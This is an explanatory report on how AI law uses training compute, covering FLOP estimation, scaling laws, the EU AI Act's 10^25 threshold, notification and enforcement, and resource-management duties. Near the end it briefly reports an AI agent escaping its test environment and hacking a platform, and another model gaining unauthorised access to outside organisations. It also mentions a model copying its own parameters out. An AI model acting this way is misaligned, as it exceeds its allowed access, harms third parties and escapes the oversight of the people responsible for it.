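# Should AI law regulate computing power? The EU AI Act and other regimes compared

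## What training compute is and how a law can use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to build an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release. A model such as the one behind a chatbot consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, computers feed text or other data through the model, measure how far its predictions are from the right answers, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. Each repetition uses chip time and electricity, so a developer knows fairly well how much arithmetic went into a model and can usually estimate the figure before training begins.

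Lawmakers have begun to write training compute into rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. An American executive order of 2023 told developers to report their largest training runs, and American export rules restrict who may buy the chips. These measures require very different things, and the AI Act does not limit how much computation developers may use. Judging any of them requires understanding how operations are counted and what a large count indicates.

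### Total operations and operations per second

Training compute is the total number of calculations that chips perform to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. It is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Run for a week at that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A law can use total FLOP to set rules for models and FLOP/s to set rules for data centres.

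Training OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, according to a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 120 times as much. A single A100 at full speed would need nearly 3,900 years to do that much computation. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace training runs grow tenfold in roughly twenty months, so any fixed number in a statute soon becomes outdated.

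### Two ways to estimate it

The first method works from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter.

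Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is 3.8 × 10^25, because the exact token count was 15.6 trillion. The rule leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the passages a model handles at once. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, included that arithmetic for Llama and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The adjustment for "mixture-of-experts" models matters more. In this design, which many recent models use, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the estimate counts only those. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data in many languages, uses the same formula and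 adjustment to compare open models.

The second method works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved

The last term accounts for chips spending much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 41% of peak, the whole cluster performs about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second and would reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 66 days of uninterrupted work.

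The two methods require different information. The first needs the size of the model and of its training data, which companies often treat as trade secrets. For the second, a cloud company that rents out the chips could supply much of the information without seeing the model. The hardware method also counts every operation on the chips, whatever the training technique, but for that reason it cannot show which technique used them. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and investigate large gaps between them. They report that the two typically agree to within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

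The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let the provider, the company or body that develops a model and places it on the market, choose how to estimate training compute. In the annex, the European Commission (2025) asks for an estimate accurate to within 30% and a record of the assumptions behind it. That margin is small compared with the fourfold yearly growth in training runs, so it affects only models close to the threshold.

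Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a huge body of data, then refine it by fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples and by rewarding good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that constant re-measurement would be impractical. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that other models produce. Under the European Commission's guidance, a provider that generates 100 private samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one.

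Heim and Koessler themselves report that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. What a model can do may therefore change greatly when its compute count rises by only 1%, which is a problem for both definitions.

### Scaling laws

A count of operations would be of little interest to a legislator if it did not track something about the model. The reason to think it does is a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's "loss", a score for how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, with each tenfold increase cutting it by about 11% when the developer divided the compute well between model size and data. Later researchers revised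 the shape of the curve without overturning the general finding, and *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again reports an approximate power law for ordinary language models. The textbook form is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, points out that α is small in many language-model experiments, so very large increases in compute buy modest reductions in error. The exponent also changes from one experimental setting to another, which makes the law a local description and no guarantee about the next model.

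Lower prediction error has gone with broader ability, and developers can sometimes forecast the gain. Before training its largest Llama model, Meta predicted the model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions, by fitting curves to its older Llama 2 models and to small models of at most 10^22 FLOP. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports, the forecast was only slightly too low, although the final run was 3,800 times the size of the largest of those small runs. Not every skill can be forecast this well. Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than it predicts performance on any single task. This limits its use to a regulator worried about one task, such as help with computer intrusion.

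### Five legal uses of compute

A law can put computing power to work in at least five ways.

- A compute cap forbids anyone to exceed a stated amount.
- A compute threshold lets developers cross a stated amount but attaches legal duties to those who do, as the AI Act does at 10^25 FLOP.
- A compute reporting duty obliges companies to tell an authority about their training runs, their computing clusters or the customers who rent them.
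- Control of chip supply restricts who may buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, as the United States has done towards China since October 2022.
- A resource-management duty obliges a provider to organise the people, equipment and supplies that its quality system needs.

Governments often combine these measures. A threshold can determine who has to report, and reports can help an authority enforce a cap. The resource-management duty differs from the others because it concerns whether a provider has organised the resources it needs, not how much computation a model took. The AI Act contains such a duty for high-risk AI systems, those in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. Some descriptions call it "capacity management", an information-technology term for planning and monitoring computing resources so that a service has enough of them. The Act's phrase is "resource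 management", and the duty is narrower than "capacity management" suggests.

### The case in principle

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for regulating AI through compute. It compares compute with the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and finds that compute has four properties the others lack or have to a lesser degree.

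Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and needs an industrial building with permits and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, because chips are physical objects whose owners can refuse to let others use them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC depended on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

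The five legal uses depend on these properties to different degrees. A threshold depends mainly on quantifiability, because it needs a number that a company can calculate and an official can check. Concentration matters little for a threshold but a great deal for export controls, which would be much easier to evade if dozens of countries made equivalent chips. A cap needs nearly all of the properties, including the means to detect a developer who trains in secret. Evidence that one use works is therefore weak evidence that another will. Sastry and colleagues write that they differ widely over which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

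Thresholds in particular have two further advantages. Heim and Koessler, like Erben and colleagues, stress timing. A developer can estimate training compute at the planning stage and calculate it before release, while a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists, and the number of users is unknown until after launch. The second advantage is that compute tracks cost. On Heim and Koessler's rough figures, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million in chip rental and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without the law having to define either. This advantage shrinks over time because the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years. A threshold that only the largest companies could reach when it was passed will gradually cover smaller ones.

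Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to game. A company can tune a model to score lower on a particular test and lose nothing of value, but if it cuts training compute without improving anything else, such as its algorithms, it gets a weaker model. Algorithms do improve, so developers need less compute every year to reach the same ability.

Agreement among these works should not count as three separate confirmations. Lennart Heim is a co-author of all of them.

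### An input and not a harm

The basic objection to regulating by training compute is that it doesn't directly measure harm, which comes from how people use a model or how it fails. Heim and Koessler note that training compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". A huge model may be harmless, while a small specialised one, trained on biological data for example, might be dangerous. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) calls figures such as 10^25 arbitrary and argues that training-compute thresholds miss agents that gain much of their skill from inference compute, the computation a finished model uses each time it answers or acts. Erben and colleagues favour thresholds but also accept that the link between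 pre-training compute and ability has weakened.

One reply from defenders is that waiting for the harm may be too late. A finished model runs on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it, and people can copy, steal or publish it, after which no authority can find every copy. Sastry and colleagues compare this to chemical weapons, where governments control the precursor chemicals as well as the weapons. The argument is strong for the gravest dangers but very weak for everyday ones such as a biased hiring tool, where the harm depends on the setting and a court or regulator can act afterwards.

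The other reply is that a crude measure can still be useful for sorting models. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an "initial filter" that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards each one needs. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold this way, placing extra duties on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, although harm does not begin at exactly that number. If the filter catches a harmless model, the provider has to do some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because it will go unnoticed unless the law gives officials another way to reach it.

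The defence does not apply to a cap. Under a cap, the operation count alone decides whether a model can be built, so no later test can correct a mistake, and useful models above the limit are never built. Anyone proposing a cap needs either evidence of a much closer link between computation and danger than a threshold requires, or a reason to think that missing one dangerous model would do more harm than blocking many harmless ones.

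## The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold and what follows from crossing it

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the large-scale dangers it might pose, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Act doesn't limit how much computation a provider may use, and a company needs no permission to start training a model of any size.

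The Commission's first draft of the law, from April 2021, contained no such class. It sorted AI systems by use, with strict duties in sensitive areas such as hiring, and a model without any particular purpose fitted that scheme badly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the draft. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the makers of the large models behind such products. That autumn France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for models. In December 2023 the negotiators settled on two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to provide some documentation, but only the providers of the most capable models would have to manage systemic risk. The negotiators used training compute to identify models in the upper tier.

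The duties in both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus amendments changed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the threshold is still 10^25 in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### A presumption about capability

Under Article 51 (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page), a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider shows otherwise.

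The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to such capabilities, can spread at scale and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The threshold therefore rests on two inferences, that a model trained with a large number of operations has leading capabilities and that such capabilities create large-scale risk.

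Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the standard for "most advanced" changes over time. A model that ranked near the top in 2024 may be ordinary in 2027, even though its operation count is the same. The legal threshold changes only by amendment, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it, or add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Whether the Commission should do so now is disputed.

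Under the Act, a model trained with less than 10^25 operations could also qualify directly through its test results, but the Commission's guidelines make this unlikely in practice. According to the guidelines, only the compute threshold and a related rule for modified models can trigger a provider's duty to notify until the Commission adopts further rules naming benchmarks. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

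### Notice before training starts

The provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The two weeks run from the day the model meets the threshold or the day the provider learns that it will.

That wording often moves the deadline to before training starts. Developers allocate computing power to a large run in advance, so they can know early whether the run will pass 10^25, according to a recital of the Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles). The European Commission concludes that a provider should estimate the total before it begins the "large pre-training run". If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking its actual and expected use during and after training, in case the total later passes the threshold.

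The notice can be short. It gives the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describes how the provider arrived at the number, including any approximations. It does not have to contain test results, because there may be no model to test yet.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission expects benchmark results as evidence. A provider that has not finished training the model may submit forecasts based on scaling laws. The Commission also strongly advises including the model's architecture, its size, the amount of training data and the tools it will be able to use. It considers how far the model exceeds 10^25, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 starts from a better position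 than one at 10^26.

The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class. If a provider trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, the Commission considers that the risk remains and that the provider must keep managing it. The refusal training can count towards the provider's duty to reduce systemic risk.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Before a rejection, the Commission sends the provider a draft of the decision, and the provider may respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission may later put the model back in the class.

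A provider that files nothing at all risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model without its cooperation.

### Designation below the line

The Commission may designate a general-purpose model as presenting systemic risk even if its training took far fewer than 10^25 operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Act created to advise the AI Office.

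Annex XIII lists seven criteria for these decisions, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as estimated cost, training time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can use;
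- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

Several of these criteria have nothing to do with computation. A cheap model could enter the class because many European companies use it, and a small model could enter because it does unusually well on tests. This partly answers the objection that an operation count misses small but dangerous models, but designation applies only to general-purpose models. A model trained on protein data, with no competence at anything else, falls outside this part of the Act however dangerous it might be.

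Designation also depends on officials finding the model. A provider below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, so the AI Office has to learn about the model from its experts, complaints, the press or its own inquiries. The duties then start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons, and it may ask again six months after each refusal. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of all models in the systemic-risk class, while protecting trade secrets.

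### The duties in Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk have four additional duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

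Providers must keep assessing risk after launch as well as before it, because the European Commission regards a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and including everything the same provider later does to the model. In its guidelines, the Commission also interprets "serious incident" to include major security breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems.

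The Act largely lets providers choose how to comply. They can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out specific measures, or show that they comply in some other adequate way. The Commission expects providers that do not follow the code to report what they do instead, for example by comparing their measures with those in the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

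A provider that publishes its model's parameters under a free and open-source licence, and doesn't charge for the model, is exempt from much of the documentation requirements, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk class. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, providers of open and closed models have the same four duties, although an open model's provider cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

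None of these duties requires a provider to use less computation or to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The duties also do not increase with the operation count. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations falls under the same article as one trained with 10^27, although providers should in principle fit their safeguards to the risks they find.

### Records of compute and energy

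The Act has a separate rule on computation that applies well below 10^25. Article 53, set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the computational resources used for training (for instance, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know the energy consumption may work it out from the computing resources used.

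This is a mild form of compute reporting. The provider records the numbers and gives them to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It does not have to publish them. It also does not have to share them with companies that build products on its model, because Annex XII, which lists the information those companies receive, does not include training compute. Open-source providers below the systemic-risk class don't have to keep this documentation.

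Figures from different providers may also be hard to compare, because one company might measure electricity at the chip and another at the building, with cooling included. Article 53 lets the Commission set common methods for calculating compute and energy. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a Commission consultation on how to measure energy across a model's life, from training to everyday use. The consultation could also lead to an energy and emissions label for AI.

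### The lower line at 10^23

These documentation duties apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of tasks. Because that definition has no numerical test, the European Commission added one, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

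The Commission chose 10^23 because a recital of the Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters. It estimated the compute used to train eight models of about that size (0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters) and got 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, would exceed this threshold. At Heim and Koessler's rough prices, renting chips for a 10^23 FLOP training run would cost about $70,000, so small companies can afford to train models in this tier.

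The 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models is only an indicator, and a model's capabilities override it in both directions. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. It generates text and exceeds the threshold tenfold, but it is not general-purpose because transcription is a narrow task. A chess program or weather model trained with that much compute would not qualify either. A model below the threshold that turns out to be broadly competent does count as general-purpose. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and may add benchmarks later.

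### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, generating synthetic data, and the earlier training of any existing model whose parameters the provider merges into the new one or uses as a starting point.

The exclusions follow less of a pattern. The compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if anyone can download the data, since a developer often can't tell it from other public text. Training auxiliary models, such as the "reward models" that grade a chatbot's answers during fine-tuning, does not count either. The training of parent models is also excluded, which leaves a gap. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs (a technique called distillation) may inherit much of the larger model's ability while its own total stays under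 10^25. It can then enter the class only by designation.

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Modern chips can do low-precision arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers, much faster than high-precision arithmetic, so a developer that switches to it gets more operations for its money and approaches the threshold sooner.

It is less clear when counting stops. The relevant recital refers to computation used "prior to deployment". Under the guidelines, however, later development by the same provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, and providers should keep monitoring the total. On the Commission's reading, a model below the threshold at launch could cross it through later training, but a provider could cite the recital to argue the opposite.

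### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies train an existing model further for their own purposes. If each of them became a provider under the Act, thousands of small firms would owe documentation for models they hardly changed. The European Commission therefore treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

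Modifiers often don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. In that case they use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

The Commission made the test relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. When it wrote the guidelines in 2025, it acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to qualify. A company whose modification qualifies has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55, on the reasoning that the original provider could not have foreseen the risks of so large a change.

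### An invented model

Suppose a company plans a language model with 200 billion parameters and intends to train it on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 2.4 times the threshold. An estimate 30% lower would still be about 1.7 × 10^25, so the Commission's margin of error doesn't affect whether the model crosses the threshold. Suppose also that the company trains without interruption on a cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1, which performs about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second.

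| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company approves the plan and its estimate | The two weeks for giving notice begin |
| 15 March | Two weeks have passed | The notice must have reached the Commission |
| 1 April | Pre-training starts | The model's lifecycle begins |
| 18 April | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP | The model meets the threshold |
| 13 May | Pre-training ends | The company may continue to fine-tuning and release |

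The company reports "2.4 × 10^25 FLOP" and explains that it calculated this figure by multiplying parameters by tokens. The Commission learns of the model at least a month before it crosses the 10^25 threshold and about two months before it is complete.

The company could contest the classification at the same time. Its model would take less computation than Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024, so the company could reasonably argue that the model is not among the most advanced. It would need benchmark forecasts to support this, because better algorithms can make a new model perform as well as an older one trained with much more computation. Until the Commission agrees, the company has to carry out all four duties.

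The firm may meanwhile train the model as planned, or double the training data and reach 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It may release the model in the EU without a licence, either by publishing the parameters or by selling access. If another firm modified the model and knew the original training compute, it would become a provider only if the modification used more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same formula, that means training on about 6.7 trillion further tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

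A smaller plan would be harder to classify. With 8 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the estimate is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and no notice is due. If the company then uses a model of the same size to write 1.5 trillion tokens of private training text, at two operations per parameter for each token, it adds 6 × 10^23 FLOP and reaches 1.02 × 10^25. The margin of error also matters here, because with an estimate of 9.6 × 10^24 the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

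The duties also depend on the company placing the model on the EU market, whether by selling access there, offering the model for download or building it into an app. Under the guidelines, purely internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding use of the model in the EU. If another company puts the model into a European product anyway, that company becomes the provider. A laboratory that keeps a model for its own research may have no duties under these rules, however much computation it used to train the model.

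### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission may demand information and documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

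The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, also lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases, even before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must at first sight point to an infringement. This is the nearest the EU rules come to a power to stop a model, and the amount of computation alone cannot trigger it.

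Under the same regulation, officials can ask for a model's source code and parameters, access to the systems that host it, and the same level of access as the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot monitor the evaluation. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings.

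Officials intend to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues", in effect working meetings with providers, and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. It adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. Companies that build on others' models can report problems to the AI Office through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

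Staff numbers limit how much the AI Office can supervise. Of its 140 employees, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The threshold reduces the number of models to supervise, but evaluating even one leading model with full access to its parameters requires specialists who are scarce and whom AI companies also want to hire.

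The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Office has 40 people working on safety, little more than one for each company. A Commission spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also named cybersecurity.

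None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute, though the questions about how companies train their models may well have included one. The Commission can in any case demand the Annex XI documentation, which should include the compute figure. Compute probably mattered more in determining which providers received which questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Models are usually placed in that category because their training compute exceeded 10^25 operations.

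By October public attention had turned to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes the AI Office's requests to both companies after incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Euronews reported that the companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient.

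Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts at pre-training, and providers should manage risks from then on. If the narrower reading of the Act prevails, a provider may have to tell the Commission about a model before training begins but not have to explain what the model does during testing.

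## What the EU requires of providers in managing computing resources

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to cover thirteen subjects in its quality management system, one of which is "resource management". The provider must also tell customers what hardware the system needs, prepare for faults, and record the computing resources used to build it. These duties do not limit how much computing power a provider may use, and none applies before December 2027. The Act does not require capacity management. The phrase does not appear in its provisions on providers' resources, and the Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, did not add it.

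The rules for high-risk systems belong to a different part of the Act from the 10^25 presumption, which concerns general-purpose models. A high-risk system is usually a product for a particular purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants, and it may need very little computation.

### Article 17 and security of supply

Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, the European Commission's copy of the amended text, lists what this must cover, including design checks, data handling, incident reports and record-keeping. Point (l) reads in full: "resource management, including security-of-supply related measures".

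The Act defines neither "resource management" nor "security of supply". On an ordinary reading, resources include staff, money and equipment such as computers. Security of supply means being able to keep obtaining what the system depends on. A cloud company might end a contract, new chips might take a year to arrive, or another firm might withdraw the model the product runs on. A provider with a plan for such events has some evidence that it complies with point (l).

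Capacity management would also require the provider to forecast the load on its computers, measure how much of their capacity it uses, and add machines before capacity runs short. Article 17 doesn't list these steps, and a provider that meets its resource management duty in some other way has complied. A provider could still choose to take them as part of resource management, which would be sensible for a service that depends on scarce chips.

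Under the amended Article 17, small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger companies, can have simpler quality management systems as long as they keep the rigour their products need. An authority therefore cannot expect a start-up to plan its computing in as much detail as a multinational.

### How Spain and the standards bodies interpret it

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), interprets point (l) in detail in a guide that grew out of a pilot "sandbox", where companies try out compliance with officials' help. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the Digital Omnibus. It bases its interpretation on ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, which divides resources into people, infrastructure, working environment, the means of monitoring and measuring, and the organisation's knowledge.

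AESIA's guide classes computers as infrastructure, together with software and communications technology. Its example is the equipment a provider needs to test its system for cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness. The guide lists temperature, lighting, noise and the prevention of stress under working environment. AESIA also suggests who might be responsible for each subject in Article 17. It proposes a member of the human resources team for resource management, so it probably does not see the duty as mainly about computing capacity. AESIA quotes the words on security of supply but gives no separate advice about them.

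Clause 7.1 of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard for quality management under the Act, requires the provider to determine and provide the resources that its quality system needs. The provider must consider its staff and their skills, specialist knowledge, infrastructure and working environment, security of supply, and time. The clause does not mention computing power by name.

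Clause 9.2, on suppliers, is more concrete. It covers hardware and software from outside the company, as well as services such as model training. The provider must set criteria for choosing suppliers, including their past reliability, and must keep checking their performance. A company that rents chips from a cloud firm would need to check whether that firm delivers what it promised, but would not need to justify how many chips it rents.

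Another clause, on environmental sustainability, comes closest to encouraging providers to limit computation. Under it, a provider "should" have processes for identifying and reducing the system's environmental impact, which could include using less computation. This is a recommendation, however, because standards use "shall" for requirements.

A draft standard has no special legal effect. The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that national standards bodies could comment on this draft until 27 December 2025 and that its wording might change. The finished standard gains special legal effect only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Authorities will then presume that a provider following it meets the corresponding duties, though they may still ask questions or rebut the presumption.

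The AESIA guide and the CEN-CENELEC draft both treat resource management as having what the quality system needs. They are not fully independent, because the guide starts from ISO 9001 and the draft includes an annex matching its clauses to the same standard. A court could interpret point (l) more broadly, but it would still struggle to find a limit on computing power in a duty to have sufficient resources.

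### Hardware, backups and records

Article 13(3)(e) requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the computational and hardware resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and the maintenance it requires. This information is for the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A hospital buying diagnostic software, for example, can check whether its servers are powerful enough. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, so a hospital that knowingly ran the software on weaker machines could be in breach.

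Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The Act leaves the choice of plan to the provider, who could run a second server that takes over when the first fails, or stop the software and pass its cases to a human, which takes no extra computing power.

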